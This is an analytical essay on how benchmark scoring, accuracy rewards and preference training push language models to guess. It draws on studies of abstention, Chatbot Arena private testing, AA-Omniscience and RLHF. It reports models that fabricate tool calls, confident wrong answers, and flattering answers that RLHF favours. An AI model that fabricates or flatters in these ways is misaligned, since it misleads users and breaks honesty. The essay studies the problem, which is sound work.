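In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) separates three points at which abstaining can help or hurt a model: the reward during training, the ranking of finished models, and the decision to use a model in a product. Changing a benchmark's scoring rule would change the ranking, but it would change the training reward only if developers also train on that benchmark's questions. The harm from a wrong medical or legal answer counts mainly in the product decision, which the ranking does not control.

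Some developers train on benchmark questions. GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, serves both as a test and as material for reinforcement learning. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose that two of eight attempts are right, five are wrong and one is "I don't know". Only the right answers earn a point, so the average is 0.25. The right answers score 0.75 above average and become more likely. The wrong answers and the abstention all score 0.25 below average, so the algorithm discourages them equally.

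If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. An accuracy reward therefore teaches a model to keep answering questions it sometimes gets right, but doesn't directly teach it to answer questions it has no chance of getting right. The habit of answering may still spread to those questions. The habit comes from the reward, but its spread depends on how the model generalises, so even this most direct route involves both explanations.

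Scores can also shape a model without serving as a reward. The developers of Olmo 3 chose training text by testing small trial models. A team that does this might drop text that teaches a model to admit ignorance, because the trial model would lose the points it gets from lucky guesses.

Companies face commercial pressure to score well on benchmarks because high rankings bring publicity. In April, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 ranked first in the Intelligence Index by three points. It also reported that the model gave wrong answers far more often than its main rivals when it did not know something. A company that wants that publicity has more reason to raise its total score than to fix this weakness.

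### How shared tests came to steer research

In what AI researchers call the *common-task method*, several teams work on the same problem with the same data, and their systems are scored by an agreed rule on examples held back from them. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a 2024 history by the sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson, traces the field's reliance on this method to the late 1980s, when funding had collapsed and the US government wanted measurable progress on tasks of military and commercial interest. Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks gave researchers clear goals and let the field grow quickly, but discouraged work that did not raise predictive accuracy.

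In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) list some of the later landmark benchmarks and competitions, including TREC, the WMT shared tasks in language processing, ImageNet, and GLUE for language models. They think the boom in generative AI has made leaderboards more important, because rankings now influence funding and press coverage as well as research.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

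Singh and colleagues studied Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard founded in 2023 on which users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The study provides little evidence about hallucination, because votes measure approval rather than truth. But it documents how developers choose among versions of a model, which they usually do privately.

The study covers two million comparisons and 243 models from 42 developers, between January 2024 and April 2025. The organisers let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the score they liked best. Meta had 27 private versions on the Arena in one month before it released Llama 4. The version on the public leaderboard was also not guaranteed to be the one that customers could use.

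Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. If 27 scores differ only by chance and follow a bell curve, the highest will on average be about two standard deviations above the true value. If the versions really differ, the company also selects the one voters like most. Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every score permanently and allow each developer perhaps three private versions at a time.

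Singh and colleagues also found that training on data from the Arena can raise a model's scores. Google received an estimated 19.2% of this data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with openly available weights together received 29.7%. The researchers trained models on mixtures containing different amounts of Arena data. Raising its share from none to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test made from similar prompts. They regard this as overfitting to the leaderboard, but some of the gain could be real improvement at the kind of request Arena users make, since a win rate on similar prompts cannot distinguish between the two.

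Several members of the team work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of their models appeared there less often than its rivals. The facts about private versions and shares of data can still be checked. The evidence that developers select for scores is therefore strong, but it doesn't show that Meta or anyone else passed over a more truthful version.

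### Whether rewarding accuracy reduces abstention

Developers train *reasoning models* to work through a problem at length before answering, often by rewarding correct final answers. If rewarding accuracy discourages declining to answer, these models should decline less often than the models they were built from.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions that call for abstention. Some questions had no known answer, some left out necessary details, and others rested on a false premise or outdated information. Reasoning training made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which developers explicitly train these models on. Using a larger model helped little.

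The 24% figure may not hold for reasoning models in general because, as Ravikumar notes, it is an average over only two pairs of models, each a reasoning model and its ordinary counterpart. Reasoning training also changes the example answers and their length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. *AbstentionBench* shows that a model can get worse at abstaining while it gets better at mathematics, but it doesn't show which part of the training is responsible.

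Lost knowledge is unlikely to be the reason models answer unsolvable problems. According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but still don't abstain when it isn't. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar problem in ordinary models, whose circuits for abstention were often too weak to prevent an answer.

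Yin and colleagues, in *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), looked at a different kind of invention. Many models can call on tools such as a search engine or a clock. Yin and colleagues gave models requests for which no tool was available, or only an irrelevant one, and checked whether the models admitted it or made up a tool call. They then ran four experiments:

- Reinforcement learning on tasks that involved tools increased the inventions.
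- So did reinforcement learning on mathematics problems alone, although these involved no tools at all.
- The increase also appeared in models that had learned to reason by copying another model's answers, and in models whose reasoning mode the user can switch on.
- Further controls linked the increase to reasoning itself more closely than to reinforcement learning in general or to a decline in following instructions.

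The mathematics experiment, which used GSM8K, had the most striking result. Ravikumar attributes it to training that rewards only a matching number, which teaches a model to always produce an answer, even to requests it should decline. On this account, a scoring rule for school arithmetic can lead a model to make false claims about software tools.

The last two experiments fit this explanation less well. Switching on a reasoning mode changes neither the model's weights nor the reward that shaped them, yet the model fabricates more. The reward may have shaped how the model behaves in that mode, so that its effect appears only when the mode is on. Or long reasoning may lead models to fabricate whatever the reward was. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing reasoning models trained with and without credit for declining to answer.

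Telling the models not to invent tools helped only slightly. Training them on pairs of better and worse responses made them invent tools less often, but also made them less useful.

Later results are mixed. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) asked models 350 short questions about artworks and papers that were either invented or real but obscure. GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more often with reasoning, especially on the obscure items, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less often with it. Models of all kinds were better at declining questions about invented items than about obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training data contains just enough about something like an obscure painting to prompt a guess.

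Reasoning training therefore doesn't always reduce abstention, and the difference must come from how OpenAI and DeepSeek carried it out. The reward may be the cause, but neither result shows what the reward was. Wei and colleagues' experiment is still the clearest evidence that accuracy rewards matter, because its two reinforcement-learning runs differed only in whether "I don't know" scored better than an error.

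### What AA-Omniscience measures

If shared leaderboards push every developer towards guessing, models from rival companies should guess at similar rates. The most useful test for this comparison is AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions from Artificial Analysis on subjects including law, health, business and software. A grading model marks each reply as correct, incorrect, partially correct or not attempted. The hallucination rate is

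incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

The rate is thus a share of the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, not of all its answers. A rate of 86% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 86% of those questions. A separate *net score* subtracts the percentage of incorrect answers from the percentage of correct ones.

The original version had 6,000 questions. The table shows results for the leading models of three companies, as reported in April 2026 by Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard and its article on GPT-5.5. The first three columns for Gemini and Claude are approximate because they are calculated from the published rate and net score.

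| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% | 26 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered about the same number of questions correctly, but GPT-5.5 gave about 15 more wrong answers per hundred questions. GPT-5.5 scores higher than Gemini only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about a tenth of a point. Claude Opus 4.7 gave so many fewer correct answers that GPT-5.5 outscores it until the penalty reaches about two-thirds of a point.

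Google had reached this position with a single model update. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the model's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points below that of Gemini 3 Pro, so the older model's rate was about 88%. Gemini 3 Pro had answered 56% of the questions correctly, so accuracy barely fell. A model can evidently achieve high accuracy without guessing whenever it is unsure.

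In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with a 3,000-question version that omits questions that had become too easy. Results from the two versions are not comparable. The new version's leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, with a hallucination rate of 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly, which makes its hallucination rate roughly 57%.

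A poor model can have a low hallucination rate. On a late leaderboard for the original version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that can hardly have contained much knowledge. The Gemini 4 models also answer fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2, either because they contain less knowledge or because they decline more questions they could have answered. The three highest net scores all belong to settings of Fable 5.2, and the lowest of the three is 64, so any other model with a 4% hallucination rate can have an accuracy of at most about 66%.

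### Whether the companies simply want different things

Gaps this large suggest that public leaderboards don't force every company to build a model that guesses. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete on much the same tests, most of which give no credit for abstaining. Yet their models range from answering almost everything to declining most of what they don't know, so each company's training choices must matter a great deal.

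Defenders of the structural explanation can reply that the companies value different measures. Someone who mainly wants correct answers would choose Fable 5.2 over Gemini 4, and so would someone who subtracts as much for an error as they add for a correct answer. With a penalty of nine points per error, Fable 5.2 would score about −29, worse than a program that never answers. Each company may have built the model that its own internal criteria favored, in which case the gap does come from a difference in criteria.

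Older results give this reply some support. Ravikumar reprints 2024 SimpleQA scores for four OpenAI models and four Anthropic models. Applying Artificial Analysis' formula to these scores gives hallucination rates of 69% to 99% for the OpenAI models and 20% to 51% for the Claude models. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 still had a higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 4.7.

But the companies' profiles have changed. Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 on the original version of AA-Omniscience, with an accuracy of 67%. Those figures imply a hallucination rate of about 73%, twice that of Opus 4.7 on the same version. Google went from one of the highest rates among leading models to the lowest. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini abstained on more than half of SimpleQA questions, while its older o4-mini hardly abstained at all. If preferences explain these figures, the preferences changed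 several times within about two years.

The larger weakness of the reply is that it fits any result, because one can suppose that a developer wanted whatever rate its model has. This could be tested if companies published their rewards and the internal scores they use to choose between versions, but few do. Until then, the differences in rate rule out a strong claim about public leaderboards but cannot show whether a company's rate results from its reward or from the rest of its training method.

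### Measures on which the laboratories look alike

The gap also depends on the test. The main part of *HalluHard* has 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and programming, each followed by two more turns of conversation. Models must cite sources for their factual claims. A claim counts as a hallucination if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support it, except in programming, where the judge assesses whole responses. Without web search, the best models from the three companies had similar scores.

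| Model, without web search | Average hallucination rate |
|---|---:|
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 53.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% |

Models from the same company differed more. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model than Opus, had a rate of 79.5%, and GPT-5-nano reached 85.1%. Web search lowered Opus 4.5's rate to 30.2%. Another benchmark, *HalluWorld* (2026), checks answers against artificial worlds where the truth is fixed in advance. On its hardest grid-world tasks, GPT-5.5 hallucinated 17.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 17.8%.

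These tests used partly different models from those in the AA-Omniscience table, so the comparison is loose. Fan and colleagues found that models abstain far more on short factual questions than in long answers. The laboratories' models may therefore differ mainly in how readily they decline short questions, and much less in how reliable they are once they start writing. That would suggest the difference comes from the threshold for answering, which a reward can easily change, rather than from how the models store or retrieve facts.

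Google DeepMind has examined consistency, another quality that most leaderboards leave out. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. From these answers, the researchers estimate how often a model would get all four variants in a family right four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16.

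This standard is much stricter than ordinary accuracy. A model that answers a question correctly in five of six attempts has 83% accuracy on it, but the chance that four attempts drawn from those six are all correct is only one in three. The top five models averaged 96% to 98% on single attempts, but 80.5% to 92.4% on whole families. According to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026), the leaders were OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

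Kelly and colleagues blame the way the field evaluates models. Benchmarks usually measure whether a model can solve a hard problem in one or several attempts, so developers have little reason to find out whether it solves an easy one every time. The results partly support this. Twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic differed little on the kind of success that leaderboards measure, but widely on consistency, which leaderboards ignore. The chance of at least one success in a family ranged only from 98.5% to 100%, while the chance of 16 successes ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

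Other causes contribute. The 12 include cheaper, faster models, and Kelly and colleagues deliberately kept questions that some models had failed. A model that was right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 answers right in about 61% of families, but the top five averaged 85.8%, so their errors must cluster in particular families. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers were failures of visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. Poor visual perception looks like an ordinary engineering problem, even if better tests would have exposed it sooner. The exam also measures consistency and not abstention, so a high score doesn't show that a model abstains when it should.

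### Whether leaderboards have to change first

Several companies have used post-training to make their models abstain more often, while most benchmarks kept their old scoring rules. Ravikumar treats this as the strongest objection to the view that benchmarks must change before models can become reliable. Ravikumar replies that such training helps when a model can detect its uncertainty, but probably fails when the model is confident in a wrong answer. Ravikumar would drop the claim that benchmarks must change if post-training alone brought errors below 10% on a suitable test of questions the model cannot answer in its circumstances, such as what time it is when it has no clock.

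The Gemini 4 models achieved 4%, which is below that limit but doesn't meet the condition, because AA-Omniscience questions have answers, which the model may or may not know. The scoring had also begun to change before Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro, because it had added AA-Omniscience to its Intelligence Index in January 2026.

That change gives developers a nontrivial incentive to reduce hallucination. In the November version of the index, Artificial Analysis weights accuracy on the test at 10% and avoidance of hallucination at 5%. Under those weights, a model with GPT-5.5's April results would gain about two index points by replacing half its wrong answers with abstentions while keeping its correct ones. GPT-5.5 led its rivals by three points that month. Google's low rates could therefore be a response to the new scoring as easily as evidence that developers do not need it.

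## What happens when the scoring rule is changed

If a scoring rule causes false answers, changing the rule should reduce them. Researchers have tried this in three ways. The first is to rescore answers a model has already given. This may change the model's rank, as it did for GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, but it doesn't change the model's behaviour. The second is to state the new rule in the question and see whether the model adapts. The third is to train the model on the new rule, which comes closest to what the structural explanation describes.

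### A check that accuracy scoring discourages

In their *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues tested whether different scoring rules would encourage a developer to adopt a simple remedy for hallucination. In this remedy, a model answers each question twice, independently, and judges whether the answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and abstains if they don't.

The researchers ran this consistency check on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. (The guide to their code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.) In one condition, the models saw only the question. The researchers collected these answers once and rescored them at each penalty. In the other condition, they added an *open rubric* to each question, stating how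 they would score errors and abstentions. For example, they might tell the model to abstain if its chance of being right was below 75%, and say that abstaining would earn 75% of full credit. The four thresholds were 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%, equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer.

The table gives the average score per question, first without the consistency check and then with it.

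| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule not stated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

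The check lowered every model's score on ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column, but raised every score in the other three columns. A developer who went by accuracy would reject the check.

When the rule was not stated, the difference between the scores with and without a penalty is the share of wrong answers. The check cut this share from 28% to 9% for Gemini, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok and from 30% to 20% for Claude. It also reduced each model's correct answers by between 3 and 13 per hundred questions. With a penalty of little more than half a point per error, the check would have raised all four models' scores.

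Rescoring is therefore enough to make the check worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues favour open rubrics partly because the check then helps even when errors carry no penalty. In that case, however, the models were instructed never to abstain, so the check picked the better of two answers. The gain of one or two points came from the second attempt and doesn't show that accuracy scoring can reward admitting ignorance.

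Stating the rule also helped when models did not use the check. At a penalty of 1, it raised Gemini's score by 3 points per hundred questions, Claude's by 7, GPT-5's by 13 and Grok's by 20. Using the check without stating the rule helped about as much or more, raising Gemini's score by 9 points, Claude's by 7, GPT-5's by 23 and Grok's by 19. Every model scored highest with both the stated rule and the check.

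### Too little abstention at high thresholds

At the 75% and 90% thresholds, all four models without the check scored below zero, the score a program would get by always abstaining. A model scores below zero whenever the share of its answers that are correct, not counting abstentions, is below the threshold. At the 90% threshold, then, each model got fewer than 90% of its answers right. Kalai and colleagues report that the models abstained more as the threshold rose, in all cases but one, but they did not abstain enough to avoid negative scores at these two thresholds.

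Despite this overconfidence, models can still be selective about when they abstain. Without a stated rule, GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of SimpleQA questions. When Kalai and colleagues told it to guess if unsure, it answered nearly all of them. Its correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% of all questions, and its wrong answers from 20.8% to 76.7%. If its other answers stayed the same, it was right on only about 9% of the questions it had previously declined, so most of its abstentions had been sensible.

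### Why abstaining more is not the same as following the rule

A model with a 60% chance of answering a question correctly should answer when the scoring rule states a confidence threshold of 50% and abstain when the threshold is 75% or 90%. If it abstains at all three, its abstention rate looks impressive, but it has not responded to the threshold. If it abstains at 50% and answers at 90%, no single estimate of its chances can justify both decisions.

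According to Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, a model can follow the rule only if it is able to abstain, has a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and compares that estimate with the threshold. To test these requirements separately, Moon used 12 versions of small open models, one from each of three post-training stages of OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. The rule had the same wording as in the *Nature* experiment. Moon also told the model in some prompts to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain".

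The table gives the average share of questions on which the 12 versions abstained.

| Prompt | No rule | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At the 75% threshold, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% had a much smaller effect. It reduced abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the extra line and by 5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should never reduce abstention.

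Four other models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the extra line, and raising the threshold increased their abstention by at most 3.4 points. The limited room for an increase at abstention rates of over 90% therefore does not explain the result.

Without the extra line, the versions also made contradictory choices on an average of 13.5% of questions, abstaining at one threshold and answering at a higher one. The worst version did so on 40.1%. Moon notes that the stated threshold might change a model's estimate of its chances of being right, which would make some of these choices less contradictory than they look.

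The models also applied the rule poorly when they didn't have to estimate their chance of being correct. Moon showed them one of their own answers, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether they would give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. They averaged 0.182 when the prompt posed the choice abstractly, without the question and answer. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.46 when shown its own answers. But when it had to estimate the probability itself, raising the threshold increased its abstention by only 3.4 points.

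The small models still had some useful information about their own reliability. Moon asked them in a separate prompt whether each of their answers was true, used questions with known answers to convert the responses into probabilities, and had an ordinary program apply the threshold. This program gave the model's answer to 46% of questions at the 50% threshold, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%, and the answers it gave were right 71%, 82% and 89% of the time. But when Moon set up the conversion with trivia questions and applied it to questions about less well-known subjects, it scored worse at the 75% threshold than never answering would have.

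These results come mainly from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the four leading models in the *Nature* experiment responded to the threshold much better. But the 75% column of Moon's first results table would look like a success on its own. An evaluation that states its scoring rule therefore needs to vary the threshold and check which questions the model declines.

### What else in a prompt changes abstention

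Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, designed a prompt with several parts. It asks the model how confident it is, announces the scores for different outcomes, and lists five principles, such as always telling the truth. In the main version, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and an abstention earns 0.4. Answering is then worthwhile when

p − (1 − p) > 0.4,

which means when the chance p of being right is above 70%.

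The table compares this prompt with a plain request for an answer, on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects. The scores are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Questions answered | False answers, as a share of those given | Average score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 mini | 97% → 56% | 53% → 36% | −0.05 → 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% → 71% | 44% → 32% | 0.11 → 0.37 |
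| Llama 3 8B | 96% → 45% | 68% → 52% | −0.34 → 0.21 |

All three models improved a great deal under the stated rule, but a program that always abstained would have scored 0.40, higher than any of them. The leading models in the *Nature* experiment had the same problem at high thresholds.

GPT-5 mini's behaviour followed the incentive only loosely, even when the scores were extreme. With a penalty of 100 points for a wrong answer, it should have answered only when it was more than 99% sure. It still answered 69% of the questions, and 42.5% of its answers were false, compared with 41.8% when the penalty was 1 point. A reward of 40 points for abstaining had more effect, reducing false answers to 28.5%. But the model should then have abstained every time, and it still gave 68% of the correct answers it had available. Moon suggests that whether abstaining earns any reward may affect models more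 than the size of the reward.

The five principles also affected the model's behaviour, although they carried no points. When Zong and colleagues removed them and kept the scores, GPT-5 mini answered 68% of questions, up from 56%, and 42% of its answers were false, up from 36%. Removing the scores and keeping the principles raised the share of questions answered to 76% and had about the same effect on false answers. An appeal to honesty can therefore work nearly as well as a scoring rule, so better behaviour under a stated rule is weak evidence that the model is responding to an incentive.

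Simpler instructions can make models decline too many questions. Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of questions when told to say "I don't know" if uncertain. In a much smaller test, *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) found that telling GPT-4o to abstain when it lacked enough evidence stopped it from giving unsupported answers, but also made it decline one of the ten questions it had enough information to answer.

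### Training on a different reward

Changing a prompt doesn't change the model's training, so retraining is a better test of whether the reward matters. Wei and colleagues had already found that false answers fell by about 42 percentage points when training favoured abstaining over giving a wrong answer. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining. They used reinforcement learning to train two small models, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen 3 4B, on medical exam questions with four options and an added "I don't know". A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1, and an abstention earned r. Under this rule, answering scores better on average than abstaining when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2.

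| Reward for abstaining, r | Threshold | Granite: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

The results follow the incentive closely. At r = −0.5 the threshold is 25%, the chance of guessing correctly among four options, so abstaining never has a higher expected score than answering. Both models stopped abstaining. Before training, they had abstained on about 7% of questions when given the option. Qwen's wrong answers rose from 27.3% to 39.3%. The lost abstentions explain only part of this rise, because Qwen also gave fewer correct answers.

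At r = 0.3, 10.3% of the trained Qwen model's replies were wrong, compared with 32.5% for the untrained model when it had to choose one of the four options. But correct answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48.0%. The trained model lost nearly one correct answer for every error it avoided, so it is better only if the penalty for an error is more than about 0.9 points.

Granite's constant abstention was close to the best it could do, even though it looks like a breakdown in training. The untrained model was right on 47% of questions, far below the 65% needed to make answering worthwhile. Always abstaining earned 0.30 points per question. Had Granite behaved as it did after training with r = 0, it would have earned about 0.32 under the same rule, a negligible difference in a test of about 100 questions. A model that is often wrong and can't reliably tell which of its answers are right gains almost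 nothing by answering. Moon cites work by Che and colleagues in which reinforcement learning also collapsed into constant abstention, so developers need to check for it.

On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite never abstained after training with the reward alone (r = −0.25). It had abstained on only 0.03% of these problems before training, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that a model sometimes produces. Its share of wrong answers still fell from 54% to 34%, but only because it solved more problems.

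Jha and colleagues then taught Granite to abstain by supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They tried two sets of examples, and afterwards used the same reward of −0.5 for abstaining:

- In one set, they replaced a random 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know". Granite ended up with 35% correct, 26% wrong and 39% abstentions.
- In the other, they made the replacement on the questions Granite had got wrong. It ended up with 21% correct, 34% wrong and 44% abstentions.

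The second set failed even though it matches abstentions to what the model doesn't know. Jha and colleagues think too many of its examples, about 60%, taught abstention. The criterion during reinforcement learning was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the earlier fine-tuning.

### Training a model to follow any stated threshold

Under an open rubric, a model has to adjust to the threshold stated in each question, not just become more cautious. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on examples that showed when to answer at thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at 50% and none at 90%. But at 30%, a threshold missing from its training, it answered only 17%, when it should have answered more than at 50%.

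The model seems to have learned the wording of the prompts as much as the rule. At the 75% threshold it answered about 1% of questions, but when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, it answered over 93%. After training with four thresholds instead of two, the model answered fewer questions as the threshold rose (64% at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%), but adding the same sentence still removed its caution.

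Moon also trained the same model to state a well-calibrated confidence. Two of the three trained copies gave a confidence of 29% for nearly every answer. This reduced average overconfidence, but a constant number can't help anyone decide which answers to trust. Both kinds of training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which scored above constant abstention at 75%. However, Moon trained only one copy of that model with each kind.

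According to Moon, earlier experiments by Mohamadi and colleagues had similar results. A single model told the penalty responded to it only weakly, while models each trained for one penalty did well when the penalty was high. Training a model on a fixed rule may therefore be easier than teaching it to follow any rule a user states. This is a reason to change the rewards developers use, but it also makes open rubrics less certain to work.

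### Whether users want models that abstain

Even if benchmarks rewarded abstention, a company might keep its model confident because customers prefer it that way. Mohsin and colleagues say that training on human preferences rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct, and that using language models as judges can make this worse.

The evidence from Moon is more mixed. Preference training made all four families of small models more overconfident on multiple-choice questions, by 9.3 percentage points on average, while their accuracy hardly changed. But their scores under the stated 75% threshold improved during the same stage, so becoming more overconfident on multiple-choice questions evidently did not make them worse at deciding when to answer in another format.

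This objection also leaves most of the structural explanation intact. If raters reward confidence, false answers still result from a criterion, though a different one from benchmark accuracy. But the objection does challenge the idea that fixing benchmarks would be enough. Users may also dislike a bare "I don't know" more than they dislike uncertainty. In many conversations, a model could be more useful by saying "I would guess", but the tests described here count only correct answers, errors and abstentions, a limit Kalai and colleagues acknowledge.

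### What the extra caution costs to run

The consistency check needs two answers and a comparison for every question, which at least doubles the computing. According to the guide to the code, the *Nature* experiment cost $2,778.56, including $158.01 for grading. Without grading, this comes to about three cents per question under each rule for the two answers and the check. Claude Opus 4.5 cost less than a cent and Grok 4 more than four. This expense is trivial for a medical or legal question but not for a free chatbot with a billion users.

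More computation doesn't guarantee that the check will work, either. Hintsanen tested a program that compared three responses, rephrased the question and looked for support in the documents. When two documents contradicted each other, GPT-4o tended to consistently repeat one side, and the program let through unsupported answers to seven of the ten such questions.

But this overhead comes from particular techniques, and a change in scoring does not require any of them. Zong and colleagues' prompt produces the confidence and the decision in a single response. A model that has learned in training when to abstain does not need a second attempt. A scoring rule that penalises errors would let developers choose whichever effective method adds the least overhead.

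### Whether a successful remedy reveals the cause

A reward for abstaining might reduce false answers even if accuracy scoring had never caused any, just as a spelling checker removes typing errors that have other causes. The *Nature* experiment shows that accuracy scoring would lead a developer to reject a useful technique, which supports the claim that scoring lets errors persist. But it does not show why the four models guessed in the first place, because the researchers did not change the models' training.

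Adding the suspected cause and checking whether errors increase gives better evidence about what causes them. When Wei and colleagues trained a model for accuracy alone, its false answers increased. Qwen's wrong answers also increased when Jha and colleagues rewarded guessing, though their test was small. In both cases the models already made many errors before this training. A reward for guessing can therefore add to the false answers that pretraining and missing knowledge produce, but these experiments don't measure how much it has added in the leading companies' models.

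OpenAI argued in a 2025 preprint that the widespread penalising of uncertain answers "can only be addressed" by changing how existing benchmarks are scored, not by adding more hallucination tests. But developers can reduce false answers without waiting for that change. The consistency check removed between a third and about two thirds of the four models' errors while the questions and their scoring stayed the same. A company that uses such a check will lose between 3 and 13 points of accuracy on SimpleQA.

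## Human approval as the measure: flattery and persuasive errors

Developers can check a model's answer about someone's birthday against a reference answer, but many requests to a chatbot, such as for feedback on a poem or a reply to a worried customer, have no reference answer. For these, developers ask people which of two responses they prefer, and vote-based leaderboards rank finished models the same way. Both methods reward a response for how good it looks to the judge.

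### How preference training works

The usual procedure is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. People see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Some developers use a language model as the judge for part of this work.
2. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict these choices, because asking people about every response would cost too much. It gives each response a number, r, and training adjusts the numbers to fit the formula below.
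3. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model on the reward model's scores, with a penalty that stops it from moving too far from where it started.

The formula in the second step is usually

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Two responses with equal rewards should each win half the time, and a response that leads by one point should win 73% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) also gives the ideal result of the third step. Each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β measures how strongly training favours higher rewards. A popular shortcut, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model.

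Suppose a model faces a problem that it can only partly solve. It can give an honest answer that admits the gap, or a complete and convincing answer that is wrong. Before training, it gives the wrong answer 20% of the time and the honest one 80% of the time. Judges who spot the error choose the honest answer, and judges who miss it choose the complete one. The formulas then give these results:

| Judges who miss the error | Wrong answer's lead in reward | Wrong answers after weak training (β = 1) | Wrong answers after strong training (β = 3) |
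|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 2.20 | 69% | 99.5% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 37% | 76% |
| 50% | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 40% | −0.41 | 14% | 7% |

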